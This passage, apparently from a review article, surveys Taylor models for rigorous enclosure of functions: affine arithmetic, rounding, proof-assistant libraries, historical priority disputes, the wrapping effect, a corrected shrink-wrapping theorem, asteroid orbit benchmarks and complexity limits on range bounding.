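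The choice of bounder, and how much computation it justifies, depends on the shape of the function over the box. According to Neumaier, direct evaluation is good enough when the linear terms dominate, as they do on narrow boxes away from a peak or trough. The better methods matter when the quadratic terms dominate. If terms of every degree contribute strongly, the box is too large, and the result may be worse than a centred form with slopes would give.

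### Affine arithmetic, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model of order 1 keeps only the linear terms. That is enough for the linear parts of eˣ and 1 − x to cancel, which is why order 1 already reduces the excess so much in the table.

Affine arithmetic, which Stolfi and Figueiredo developed, is a close relative. It writes each quantity as

c + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + …,

where each ε is an unknown number in [−1, 1] and different quantities may share the same ε. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the two factors are 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and 0.5 − 0.5ε₁. In the product the linear terms cancel and −0.25ε₁² is left over. Affine arithmetic can't store a square, so it replaces this term with a new symbol and returns 0.25 + 0.25ε₂, or [0, 0.5]. Ball arithmetic, which starts from the same midpoints and radii but doesn't share symbols, returns [−0.5, 1].

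The new symbol distinguishes affine arithmetic from an order-1 Taylor model. When the Taylor model 1 − x²/2 ± 0.00070 is subtracted from itself, the polynomials cancel, but the remainders add up to ±0.0014. Affine arithmetic represents the error with the symbol ε₂, so the error cancels too. However, nearly every nonlinear operation adds a symbol, so a long computation must merge symbols from time to time to keep the amount of work manageable.

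Several quantities that share symbols describe a set called a zonotope. In the plane, it is a polygon that looks the same after a half turn about its centre. Each symbol contributes a line segment along which the set extends. Rotating a zonotope causes no wrapping. To rotate a square by 45 degrees, the program rotates its centre and its two segments, which gives exactly the tilted square.

Zonotopes are always convex, so they fit curved sets poorly. The points (ε, ε²) for ε in [−1, 1] form an arc of a parabola, but any zonotope that contains the arc also contains the region between the arc and the line segment joining its ends. Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of the symbols, so they can describe the arc exactly.

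A list of Taylor models is easy to convert into a polynomial zonotope. The program rescales each input to [−1, 1] and writes each remainder as a centre plus a multiple of a new symbol. The main difference is that a Taylor model encloses f(x) for each particular x, while a polynomial zonotope only has to contain the set of possible values. Methods based on polynomial zonotopes can therefore merge or replace symbols as long as the result still contains that set, even if this loses the link to the original inputs.

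### Rounding

So far the coefficients have been exact. A computer has to round them, and there are two common ways to keep the guarantee.

One approach is to make each coefficient a narrow interval, rounded outward, as Martin-Dorel and colleagues do. They also allow the expansion point to be a narrow interval, so a program can expand a function around π.

The other approach is to store ordinary floating-point coefficients and add their rounding errors to the remainder. If a program rounds 1/6 to 0.167, the coefficient is off by less than 0.0005. If that is the coefficient of x³ and x stays in [−0.1, 0.1], the polynomial's value changes by less than 0.0000005, so the remainder grows by only that much. An error of the same size in the constant term would be added to the remainder in full. COSY INFINITY, Berz and Makino's program, uses this approach.

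Interval coefficients can easily be converted to floating-point ones by taking the midpoint of each interval and adding the possible error to the remainder. Neumaier wrote in 2002 that he had seen no convincing evidence that floating-point coefficients were an essential improvement. When the inputs vary by a few percent, rounding affects only the trailing digits, so the choice between the two representations hardly matters.

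Rounding error matters more when the bound to be proved is extremely small. Douglas and colleagues had to bound the error of an approximate Calabi–Yau metric, a way of measuring distance on a curved space that string theory uses. They proved a bound of 5 × 10⁻²⁰, although a single rounding in ordinary double precision can cause a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Their program represents each coefficient as a sum of two double-precision numbers, or three where large terms cancel, and prepares the inputs in ball arithmetic with up to 512 bits. After every operation, it works out the rounding error from the computed result and adds it to the remainder. If a step's conditions fail, for example because a series might not converge, the step returns an infinite or undefined bound. This carries through to the final result and shows that the box needs another attempt.

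The computation combined this precision with polynomials of order 28 and 32 on more than 113,000 small cells.

### Machine-checked implementations

These guarantees depend on the program applying the rules correctly. A forgotten rounding error or a wrong sign can make the bounds false without any visible symptom, so several groups have implemented Taylor models in proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

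The library by Martin-Dorel and colleagues for the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, covers functions of one variable. Each of its algorithms runs inside Coq and has a proof that its remainder is wide enough. Coq's standard library lacked the form of Taylor's theorem that gives the error term, so they had to prove it first. Rocq's *package coq-interval* (2026), which proves bounds on formulas automatically, also lists Taylor models among its features and had a new release in February 2026. *A Coq Formalization of Taylor Models and Power Series*, by Park and Thies, extends the work in Coq to differential equations, using a framework that turns constructive proofs into programs for exact real arithmetic.

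*Taylor Models* (Traut and Immler, 2025) describes a library in the proof assistant Isabelle for Taylor models in several variables with floating-point coefficients. To shorten a coefficient, the program splits the polynomial into a rounded part and a leftover part that sum exactly to the original, and adds a bound on the leftover to the remainder. Traut and Immler prove that the final interval contains every value the model allows, and that the bound for a smaller domain always lies within the bound for a larger one. The library handles formulas built from arithmetic and functions such as exponentials, sines and square roots.

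Radisic (2026) announced version 1.0 of *LeanCert*, a more recent library for Lean, in January 2026. It contains proofs of the multiplication rule, with its four remainder terms, and of the Bernstein bounder, both for one variable. But Lean marks the multiplication as noncomputable, so users can prove theorems about it but can't run it. The rule for reciprocals is correct but crude. It sets the polynomial to zero and puts the entire range in the remainder, losing the dependence on x. For calculations, LeanCert mainly uses verified interval and affine arithmetic.

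By default, LeanCert runs its checks as compiled code, so anyone relying on the proof must trust Lean's compiler as well as Lean's small core. A slower mode requires trust only in the core. Radisic explained that compiled code is the default because exact fractions in long Taylor series had become very slow to simplify.

Qian and Platzer leave the fast, unverified programs as they are and check their output. For a differential equation, the program exports its Taylor models for every time step, and a checker written in Lean confirms that each remainder passes the containment test described above and that each step starts where the last one ended. They also prove that any sequence of models that passes the test with some margin can be formally proved correct in a logic for differential equations. Versions of that logic exist in the proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq and PVS, which could in principle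 recheck the proofs.

The checker was run on 17 results from three leading tools, for problems from an annual competition. It accepted all eight results from Ariadne, the longest of which had 134,888 time steps and took about half an hour to check. It rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach, eight of them at the first step.

A rejection doesn't prove that an enclosure is wrong, since a correct enclosure can fail the containment test. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to find faults in both tools. On other problems, those faults could make the tools produce enclosures that did not contain the true solution.

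## Origins, computer-assisted proofs and the integration of orbits

Mathematicians were enclosing functions with polynomials and error intervals more than thirty years before Berz and Makino popularized the name "Taylor model" in 1996. Some wanted to prove theorems in which the unknown is a function. Others wanted to compute guaranteed bounds on the path of a moving object, such as an asteroid or a particle in an accelerator.

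### From Moore to Lanford

Moore's 1962 thesis already used Taylor expansions with error intervals, in one variable. Moore calculated the error term separately, by evaluating an interval version of the Taylor polynomial. According to Neumaier, this often gives bounds that are much too wide, especially when parts of the original function cancel. A Taylor model builds up its remainder alongside the polynomial, which usually keeps it narrower.

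Around 1980, Kaucher, Miranker and others developed ultra-arithmetic, which computes with functions instead of numbers and, like Taylor models, stores each function as a polynomial with an error bound. They experimented with Chebyshev polynomials as well as powers of x, and their comparison suggests that Chebyshev expansions can be more accurate by orders of magnitude. For example, suppose a program has to drop the term x³ on [−1, 1]. A Taylor model moves the term's whole range, ±1, into the remainder, while a Chebyshev model replaces x³ with ¾x, which is never off by more than ¼. According to Neumaier, ultra-arithmetic didn't catch on because its language was needlessly abstract, computers were not ready for so much symbolic work, and its proponents stopped working on it.

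Oscar Lanford used a Taylor arithmetic at about the same time to prove the Feigenbaum conjecture. The conjecture concerns formulas such as x → rx(1 − x), applied over and over. When r passes 3, the values start to alternate between two numbers. At a slightly larger r they cycle through four numbers, then eight, and so on. The gaps between these values of r shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669, and the same factor turns up for many other formulas whose graph has a single hump. Mitchell Feigenbaum's explanation was that applying such a formula twice and rescaling the result leads towards one particular function g, which satisfies

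g(x) = g(g(λx))/λ, with g(0) = 1 and λ = g(1).

A computer can easily find a polynomial that almost satisfies this equation. Proving that an exact solution lies nearby requires working with all functions within a small distance of the polynomial at once. A polynomial with an error bound can represent such a set, while an interval of numbers can't.

In 1984, Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Hans Koch and Peter Wittwer published a full arithmetic of this kind for functions of two complex variables. They gave the Fortran code and rules for rounding, basic operations, composing functions and solving implicit equations. They left the extension to more variables to the reader. Other mathematical physicists used variants to prove estimates in quantum physics. The 2026 Calabi–Yau proof by Douglas and colleagues uses the same approach.

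### Particle accelerators and the question of priority

Berz and Makino came to the subject from accelerator physics. Makino and Berz (2017), in *Verified Computations Using Taylor Models and Their Applications*, describe the scale of the problem for the Tevatron, a ring 6.28 kilometres around. A particle near the speed of light completes about 48,000 turns a second and has to stay in the ring for about ten hours. That makes some 1.7 billion turns, each past 10,000 magnets. (The slides give about ten times as many turns, because they count ten hours as 400,000 seconds.)

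To avoid simulating every magnet in an accelerator billions of times, physicists compute a polynomial that takes a particle's position and direction before a turn around the ring and returns its position and direction after it. COSY INFINITY, the program that Berz developed for beam physics, was therefore already good at multiplying high-degree polynomials in several variables. Adding an interval remainder turned its approximations into enclosures.

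Accounts differ on who invented the method. According to Neumaier, Lanford invented Taylor forms around 1980; Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer documented them; and Berz, Makino and their student Jens Hoefkens later studied them independently. Makino and Berz replied that the earlier systems were not high-order Taylor methods.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a Taylor model. If it means a polynomial with a rigorous error bound and rules for computing with such pairs, the 1984 publication has it. The extension to any number of variables also came before 1996, since Neumaier lists a 1987 program by Kaucher that handled arbitrary dimensions. Berz and Makino's practical contribution is easier to defend. They produced an efficient program that other people could obtain, whereas Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, knew of no early package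 that was still available. Berz and Makino also made integration one of the basic operations, and used it to enclose solutions of differential equations that interval methods had failed to enclose.

### One integration step after another

A program can't usually enclose the solution of a differential equation over a long time in one go. It divides the time into short steps, and the enclosure at the end of each step becomes the starting set for the next. Neher and colleagues work through an example with two quantities u and v, which change at the rates

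u′ = v and v′ = u².

At the start, u lies in [0.95, 1.05] and v in [−1.05, −0.95]. The Taylor model method writes these as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b can each take any value in [−0.05, 0.05]. It then treats a and b as variables, like the time τ.

The polynomial part comes from Picard iteration, which puts a guess for the solution into the right-hand sides, integrates, and uses the result as the next guess. Starting from the constants 1 + a and −1 + b, one round gives

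u = 1 + a − τ + bτ,

v = −1 + b + (1 + a)²τ.

After two more rounds, and after dropping every term above degree 3, the polynomial for u is

u = 1 + a − τ + bτ + τ²/2 + aτ² − τ³/3.

The one for v looks similar, with a few more terms.

Next the program finds the remainders by applying the containment test from Qian and Platzer's example to u and v together. The test succeeds with remainders of about [−0.00005, 0.00008] for u and [−0.00018, 0.00016] for v.

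Setting τ = 0.1 gives the state at the end of the step:

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b, plus the remainder for u,

v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a², plus the remainder for v.

The variables a and b still refer to the original starting point, so the coefficient 0.19 means that raising the initial u by 0.01 raises v by about 0.0019 at time 0.1. The term 0.1a² bends the set of possible states, so the set is no longer a parallelogram.

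For the second step, the program runs Picard iteration again from these new polynomials. The containment test must now also cover the remainders from the first step, so the new ones can't be narrower. In the example they are about twice as wide. The enclosures from all the steps form a flowpipe, a chain that contains every possible state at every moment, not only at the ends of the steps. Engineers use flowpipes to check that a system, including one with a neural network as its controller, never reaches a dangerous state.

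### The dispute over wrapping

Conventional interval methods also go step by step, but they store the set of states as a box, which the wrapping effect inflates whenever the states rotate. Rudolf Lohner's program AWA, the usual benchmark for Taylor models, reduces this inflation by storing a rotated box whose axes follow the longest edges of the moving set. It finds these axes by QR factorisation, which gives the method its name. AWA's sets still have flat sides, so it has to enclose a crescent-shaped set of states in a much larger set.

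A Taylor model can represent the crescent's shape. Makino and Berz argued in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations and the Lorenz System* that the polynomial keeps the dependence on the initial values throughout, so the program never has to repackage the set of states, "and hence there is no wrapping effect". Berz had elsewhere written of the effect's "practical elimination".

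Neumaier called this claim unfounded. The argument holds for the polynomial, but the remainder is still an upright box. Suppose each step rotates the states by 45 degrees. The polynomial rotates correctly, except for rounding, but the remainder has to be enclosed in a new upright box each time, which lengthens its sides by a factor of √2. Eight steps make a full turn and multiply the sides by 16. After 100 steps, a single rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ has grown to a remainder of about 0.1, even though a rotation doesn't enlarge anything.

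Shorter steps don't help. For a rotation by an angle α, the growth factor per step is cos α + sin α, which is closer to 1 for small angles, but a full turn then takes more steps. As the steps shrink, the growth per turn rises from 16 towards e^(2π), or about 535.

A second example from Neumaier concerns motion near an unstable resting point, where small differences really do grow. In each step the new deviations are

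6.2x − 3.8y and 6.3x − 3.7y,

where x and y are the old ones. In the long run, true differences double with every step, because the two terms largely cancel. The remainder can't take advantage of that. Its bounds add as 6.2 + 3.8 and 6.3 + 3.7, so it grows tenfold. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ reaches 1 after 15 steps, while doubling would have brought it to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

Neumaier accepted that Taylor models can drastically reduce the wrapping caused by curved sets. The dispute was over the wrapping that remains even when the equations are linear. On that point the examples seem decisive, and Berz and Makino's own programs included extra techniques to control the remainder.

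### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by slightly enlarging the polynomial's range. For example, the model x ± 0.1, with x in [−1, 1], has the range [−1.1, 1.1], and so does 1.1x, which needs no remainder. This helps in later operations. Squaring x ± 0.1 gives x² ± 0.21, which has the range [−0.21, 1.21], although a square is never negative. Squaring 1.1x gives 1.21x², which has the range [0, 1.21]. Bünger gives this example in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (2017) and adds that nobody has yet fully explained why the technique works as well as it sometimes does.

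With several variables, the program first changes coordinates so that the linear part of the model becomes the variables themselves. It then works out how far to enlarge the model and changes back. This fails when the motion has squeezed the set in one direction. If a set is a million times longer than it is wide, a remainder that is negligible compared with its length may be larger than its width, and the program has to enlarge the set enormously to absorb it.

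Shrink wrapping also loses information. The resulting polynomial still covers the set of possible states, but it no longer links each final state to its starting state. Neumaier points out that the technique therefore can't be used for problems in which some conditions apply at the end of the time interval. AWA preserves this link and can handle such problems.

Preconditioning handles squeezed sets by splitting the model in two. An inner model maps the original variables a and b to intermediate coordinates, and an outer model maps those coordinates to the state of the system. The program needs to integrate only the outer model, since the original variables enter only through the intermediate coordinates. After each step, it chooses new perpendicular axes for the outer model, using the QR method as AWA does, and moves everything else into the inner model. It then rescales the coordinates to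 keep them in [−1, 1]. The benefit takes time to appear. After two steps of the example with u and v, the preconditioned remainder for u is nearly three times as wide as the plain one.

Neher and colleagues tested all these variants on three linear systems, each with three quantities that started in [0.999, 1.001]. One system only contracts, one only rotates, and one does both. The table shows how each method performed up to time 100. "Tight" means the final bounds on the first quantity were at most about 0.003 apart.

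| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA, upright boxes | tight | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| AWA, parallelepipeds | stopped at 52.6 | tight | stopped at 75.2 |
| AWA, QR | tight | tight | tight |
| COSY, plain Taylor models | ±4 × 10²² | ±8 × 10³⁶ | ±9 × 10⁴³ |
| COSY, shrink wrapping | ±2 × 10¹¹¹ | tight | ±2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| COSY, QR preconditioning | tight | tight | tight |

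The plain Taylor models failed on rotation, as Neumaier's analysis predicts. They also failed on pure contraction, where upright boxes worked, and Neher and colleagues could not explain why. Shrink wrapping succeeded and failed on the same systems as AWA's parallelepipeds, which are tilted boxes whose edges need not be perpendicular, because the two methods do essentially the same thing for linear equations.

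Taylor models bring no advantage on these linear problems. With QR, both programs gave equally good bounds, but COSY needed 3,546 steps for the rotation and AWA 449. On the contraction, COSY needed 122 and AWA 216. Taylor models did better on the nonlinear example with u and v, where both programs used QR and polynomials of order 18. The enclosures were similar at first, but AWA's then grew rapidly, and it could not continue past time 3.75. COSY was still producing usable enclosures at time 6.

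### A flaw in the theorem

In 2002, Neumaier complained that the published descriptions of COSY's integrator did not explain how it controlled wrapping, and asked for formulas that others could check. Makino and Berz lectured on the details that year and published a theorem on shrink wrapping in 2003. The theorem gives a factor q large enough that multiplying the whole polynomial by q covers the old set together with its remainder. Neher and colleagues used the same formula for q to explain the method.

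Bünger showed that the theorem is false. One of the counterexamples is the polynomial map

(x, y) → (x, y + 0.24x² − 0.99),

where x and y range over [−1, 1] and the remainder is ±0.0052. The formula gives q = 2. For x = y = 1, the map returns the point (1, 0.25). The doubled set should contain this point, but it doesn't. To get 1 in the first place, x has to be 0.5, and to get 0.25 in the second, y would then have to be 1.055, which is outside its range.

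The original proof relied on the fact that enlarging a box around zero moves all its sides outwards. When a set around zero has a curved edge, enlarging it can leave part of the old set outside the new one. The theorem can fail even when the curvature is mild, since Bünger gives a family of counterexamples in which the nonlinear terms and the remainder can be arbitrarily small.

The corrected version stretches the domain of the polynomial and leaves its coefficients alone until the stretched variables are substituted. Suppose the linear part is already just the variables, the remainder is at most r in each of n components, and no partial derivative of the rest exceeds t in size. Then it is enough to let each variable run over [−q, q], where

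q = 1 + r/(1 − nt).

With two variables, t = 0.1 and r = 0.01, this gives q = 1.0125. The bound t must hold on the stretched domain, which depends on q. The program therefore estimates q first and then checks that the estimate is large enough.

Because of the flaw, older results obtained with shrink wrapping don't have the guarantee they were thought to have, though they may still be correct. Bünger compared verifyode, a new solver that uses the corrected method, with two programs that used the old one and with AWA, which doesn't use shrink wrapping. In an asteroid test over 2.75 years, all the programs' bounds on the first coordinate were nested, so at least those bounds don't contradict each other.

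### Asteroids, and COSY against AWA

The best-known application of Taylor models in this period was the orbit of 1997 XF11, an asteroid a few kilometres across that was predicted to pass near the Earth in 2028. Asteroid orbits are hard for interval methods because gravity is strongly nonlinear and the initial position is uncertain. *Rigorous Numerical Analysis with High-Order Taylor Models* (Hoefkens, 2001) starts from a box about 15 kilometres wide in each direction, with velocities uncertain by about 3 centimetres per second, and follows it for ten years from January 1997. The equations include relativistic corrections and the gravity of the Sun, the planets and some large asteroids.

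The program used shrink wrapping after every step. The enclosures grew slowly on average and sometimes narrowed. Extrapolating to the close approach of 2028, at a predicted distance of about 900,000 kilometres, Hoefkens expected bounds sharp enough to rule out a collision, but did not prove this, since the verified run ended some twenty years earlier. Hoefkens also acknowledges that the run was not verified for the real solar system, because it used simplified formulas for the planets' orbits. Leaving out the relativistic corrections hardly changed the width of the bounds and cut the computing time to about a tenth.

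The thesis also compares COSY with AWA on a much simpler version of the problem, a Kepler orbit, in which the Sun is the only source of gravity. Neumaier reports that AWA managed only one year of this orbit. COSY was four orders of magnitude more accurate but over 1,000 times slower. After Makino tuned the settings and formulas of both programs, AWA completed about three revolutions, or roughly five years. COSY's overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY took about 60 times as long.

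Ingo Eble later ran another comparison on the Kepler orbit of 1997 XF11, and Bünger reports Eble's results along with those for verifyode. The widths below are for the first coordinate, in astronomical units (one unit is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun).

| Program | Width after 2.75 years | Width after 5.5 years | Time for 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 0.000046 | 0.00089 | 5 seconds |
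| COSY, shrink wrapping only | 0.000194 | failed | – |
| COSY, with QR preconditioning | 0.000049 | 0.00015 | 57 minutes |
| RIOT (Eble's own program) | 0.000041 | 0.0086 | 31 hours |
| verifyode | 0.000043 | 0.00012 | 2 hours |

(The time for verifyode comes from a faster computer, but its code runs in MATLAB, which is slower than COSY's compiled Fortran.)

Over 2.75 years, AWA's bounds were as good as COSY's and took three seconds to compute instead of 28 minutes. Over 5.5 years, COSY's best version gave bounds about 22,000 kilometres apart, six times tighter than AWA's, which were about 133,000 kilometres apart. Part of this spread reflects real uncertainty in the orbit, because a velocity uncertainty of 3 centimetres per second adds up to about 5,000 kilometres in that time.

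In successive comparisons, AWA followed the orbit for one year, then about five, then 7.4 before breaking down in Eble's test. Much of its shortfall in the first comparison probably came from the choice of settings. COSY still went further, reaching 23 years without difficulty.

The case for Taylor models is clearer when the starting set is large. Makino and Berz tested the Volterra equations, which describe cycles in predator and prey populations, with the two populations starting in [0.95, 1.05] and [2.95, 3.05]. AWA could not complete a single cycle, while COSY did so in about the same computing time, with a total error of around 10⁻¹⁰. In the tests that Bünger reports, COSY's final interval for the first population was 0.42 wide. With an error that small, nearly all of the width must come from the polynomial, which reflects how far solutions from different starting points have spread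 apart, plus any overestimation in the final range bounding.

On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, AWA broke down at around time 1.5, while COSY continued past time 5. The starting box was 0.02 wide in each of three variables. Chaotic motion quickly stretches and folds even a small box, which makes it hard to follow with flat-sided sets.

COSY's lead on the asteroid comes only partly from its curved enclosures. With shrink wrapping alone, COSY could not complete 5.5 years. The solver verifyode, which has the corrected shrink wrapping but no preconditioning, reached 7.6 years, hardly further than AWA. COSY reached 23 years only when it combined its polynomials with the rotated axes that Lohner had introduced for AWA.

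## What the theorems guarantee and rule out

The orbit comparisons depended so much on settings and the choice of problem that they are a weak guide to other functions. Theorems apply more widely. Some describe how fast a Taylor model's bounds tighten as the domain shrinks. Others limit how sharp a range any fast method can compute and how wide a domain a Taylor polynomial can cover.

### The scaling theorem

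Let h be half the length of the domain's longest side. For a fixed formula and a fixed order n, the remainder of a Taylor model is at most

C · hⁿ⁺¹

once h is small enough, where C depends on the formula and the order but not on h. Halving the domain therefore shrinks an order-2 remainder about 8-fold and an order-9 remainder about 1,000-fold.

The proof follows the computation one operation at a time. Constants and x itself have no remainder. A sum adds two remainders of size hⁿ⁺¹, so its remainder is also of that size. In a product, every term of the tail contains at least n + 1 factors of x − x₀, each no larger than h, and the other new terms are old remainders times bounded factors. For the exponential, the program has to bound gⁿ⁺¹, where g is of size h. So no operation introduces an error of lower order than n + 1.

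The earlier example eˣ(1 − x) already behaves this way on fairly wide domains. At order 2, its remainder was 0.00070 for h = 0.1. The same rules give 0.00000067 for h = 0.01, which is about a thousandth as large.

The theorem requires the function to have n + 1 derivatives on the whole domain. Rounding adds a small error that doesn't shrink with h. C can also be so large that the bound is useless until h is tiny. Neumaier therefore recommends Taylor models for complicated functions whose inputs are uncertain by up to a few percent, but not for wide boxes.

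The theorem also concerns only the gap between the function and its polynomial at each point. For some tasks, such as integrating a function over a box, only that gap matters. A program integrates the polynomial exactly, and the error is at most the remainder times the volume of the box. Berz and Makino did this with up to eight variables. Neumaier, otherwise a critic of Taylor models, saw no real competition for them in verified high-dimensional integration.

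Bounding the range is different, because the program still has to bound the polynomial. Take x(1 − x) again, on an interval of half-width h whose midpoint lies h/2 to the left of the peak. With s as the distance from the midpoint, the function is a constant plus

hs − s².

This order-2 model is exact, with no remainder. Its true range, leaving out the constant, is [−2h², 0.25h²]. Direct interval evaluation bounds hs by [−h², h²] and −s² by [−h², 0], which gives [−2h², h²]. This is a third too wide, however small h is. Raising the order doesn't help, because the polynomial has no higher-order terms.

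### Approximation order

The standard measure of a range-bounding method is its approximation order. A method has order s if, for every polynomial and every box of width at most ε inside a fixed region, its enclosure is at most C · εˢ wider than the true range. The constant C may depend on the polynomial and the region, but not on the size or position of the box.

The condition on position matters because, if the interval in the last example is centred exactly on the peak, the linear term vanishes and direct evaluation gives the exact range for every h. Looking only at such intervals would overstate the method's accuracy, since a program that splits a domain can't control where the midpoints fall.

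Plain interval arithmetic has order 1, apart from near-singular cases such as a square root close to zero. Centred forms have order 2, as Moore noticed and Hansen proved. Taylor models also have order 2 when the polynomial is evaluated directly, whatever their degree. A degree-10 model can approximate the function with an error of order h¹¹ and still overestimate its range by order h².

Where the function rises or falls steadily, the true range has a width proportional to h, so an excess of order h² shrinks to zero relative to that width as the box shrinks. Around a peak or a trough, the true width is itself proportional to h², so the relative excess can stay the same.

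This causes trouble in minimisation by branch and bound, which splits the domain into boxes and discards each box whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. Near a minimum, the function rises only with the square of the distance, so in a box a few box-widths away its values are only a few times h² above the minimum. The excess can be just as large. The box's lower bound then falls below the best value found, and the program can't discard the box. Neumaier reports an analysis of this cluster effect by Kearfott and Du. With a method of order 2, the number of leftover boxes hardly depends on their size but grows exponentially with the number of variables. Below order 2, it also grows as the boxes shrink. Avoiding the effect requires order 3, and even that fails if the minimum is flat enough in some direction. For solving systems of equations, order 2 is normally enough.

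### Attempts to reach order 3

Makino's linear dominated bounder often tightens the range substantially, but it doesn't raise the approximation order. Neumaier's counterexample is −x₁² − … − xₙ², with every variable between 0.1h and 1.1h, where h is now the full length of a side. Expanding around the midpoint gives each variable a linear term with coefficient −1.2h and a quadratic term −s², where s is the variable's offset from the midpoint and lies between −0.5h and 0.5h. The bounder adds up the widths of all the quadratic terms and divides by 1.2h. It can shorten a side only if the result is less than h.

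If the program squares s by ordinary interval multiplication, each quadratic term is 0.5h² wide. Three variables then give 1.5h²/1.2h = 1.25h, so the bounder discards nothing. With a separate rule for squares, the bounder starts to fail at five variables. Shrinking the box makes no difference, because every length in the comparison shrinks in proportion. Even with the separate rule, the enclosure stays 21% too wide, whereas plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range of this function because each variable occurs only once. Neumaier concluded that success in one or two variables can be very misleading.

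Cornelius and Lohner proved that computing the exact range of the quadratic part achieves order 3, because the interval bounds of the remaining cubic and higher terms are of size h³. But the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Makino's recursive version needs 2ⁿ⁻³ · n! case distinctions for n variables. For ten variables that is about 464 million, compared with at most 59,049 for the method that solves systems of linear equations.

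A program that only needs a lower bound near a minimum can do better, because the quadratic part is normally convex there (it curves upwards in every direction). Minimising a convex quadratic over a box is easy.

| Method | Approximation order | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1 | one interval evaluation |
| Centred forms | 2 | also bounds on slopes |
| Taylor model, direct evaluation | 2 | a polynomial in all variables |
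| Taylor model, exact quadratic range | 3 | exponential in the number of variables |
| Taylor model of degree d, Bernstein bounds with splitting | d + 1 | exponential in the number of variables |

### Why sharp ranges are hard

The exponential entries in the table probably can't be avoided. Computing the exact range of a polynomial on a box is NP-hard, even for quadratic polynomials, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

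Bounding the range of a quadratic is no easier on small boxes than on large ones. If every term of a polynomial is quadratic, shrinking a box around zero tenfold divides the range by 100 and leaves the problem otherwise unchanged. A fast method of order 3 could therefore solve the original problem by bounding the range on a very small box, with an error far below the size of the range, and scaling the result back up. Centred forms already achieve an accuracy of some multiple of ε² on boxes of width ε. According to Neumaier, Kreinovich proved that getting below a small enough multiple is NP-hard.

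Settling for a rough answer doesn't help in general either. Kreinovich and Kosheleva prove in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard* that finding an enclosure at most k times as wide as the true range is NP-hard for every k. Their proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3.

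Each number s has its own variable, which ranges from −s to s. If the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, the variance of these variables can reach the average of the squared numbers, because every variable can be at an end of its range while the variables add up to zero. Otherwise the maximum variance is smaller. For 1, 2 and 4, the average of the squares is 7 and the maximum variance is about 6.89.

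A gap of 1.6% is too small to detect with a rough enclosure, but raising the variance to the 44th power turns it into a factor of more than two. An enclosure of the resulting polynomial that is at most twice as wide as the true range would be enough to determine whether the split exists. A fast way to compute such enclosures would therefore solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

The proof needs polynomials of very high degree, and Kreinovich and Kosheleva leave open whether the result holds for quadratics with every k. So the result doesn't directly rule out good rough bounds for the low-degree polynomials in most Taylor models.

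NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Lakeyev and Kreinovich (1995) argue in *If Input Intervals Are Small Enough* that interval computations are almost always easy when the inputs are narrow enough. On a small box away from peaks and troughs, a function usually rises or falls steadily in each variable, so its extremes lie at two opposite corners and can be found with two evaluations.

### How many terms a polynomial needs

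A polynomial of degree d in n variables can have as many as

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! · d!)

terms, one for each way of distributing up to d factors among the variables. For six variables and degree 4, that is 210.

| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 66 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 231 | 10,626 | 30,045,015 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |

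Many of these terms may be zero. If each variable interacts with only a few others, a program that stores only the nonzero coefficients needs much less memory. But multiplying models tends to make more of the coefficients nonzero, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

For a fixed degree, the count grows as a power of n rather than exponentially. This may be why Hoefkens and colleagues wrote that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse", where the curse is the exponential growth of work with the number of variables.

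For a rough comparison, suppose we want an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ on a box with sides of length 1 in six variables. Assume that all the constants are 1 and that the program splits the box evenly into pieces of width h. Plain intervals have an excess proportional to h, so they need pieces of width 10⁻⁶, which makes 10³⁶ pieces. If only the approximation matters, as in integration, an order-5 Taylor model has an error of h⁶ and can use pieces of width 0.1. That makes a million pieces with up to 462 terms each. With twelve variables, the same method needs 10¹² pieces with up to 6,188 terms each. The exponent is one-sixth of that for plain intervals, but it still grows in proportion to the number of variables.

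Bounding ranges by direct evaluation leaves an excess of order h², so the pieces have to be about 0.001 wide. With six variables, that requires 10¹⁸ boxes whatever the degree, no fewer than centred forms would need. Real programs split the domain unevenly and need far fewer boxes, but the hardness results make a general solution very unlikely.

Kearfott and Arazyan (2000) computed Taylor model bounds for optimisation problems they had previously found difficult, and concluded that the models may be useful for some problems but not all. Neumaier read their results as showing that Taylor models delay the curse of dimensionality very little. The claim that Taylor models cure the curse seems to rest on confusing the size of one polynomial with the number of boxes that each need a polynomial.

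Taylor models do best when large terms cancel. Neumaier's example is

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²),

which is zero for every x. On [−0.1, 0.1], plain intervals give about [−0.2, 0.02] and a centred form ±0.04. An order-5 Taylor model gives about ±0.000002. The polynomial parts cancel completely, so range bounding has nothing left to overestimate, and the full h⁶ of the scaling theorem carries over to the range. Where dependent terms don't cancel in this way, Neumaier found that the gain over centred forms is slight and doesn't justify the extra work.

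### Chebyshev models

So far the polynomial has come from derivatives at one point. A Chebyshev model has the same two parts, a polynomial and a remainder, but it fits the polynomial to the whole interval. It uses the Chebyshev polynomials, which on [−1, 1] are

Tₖ(x) = cos(k · arccos x),

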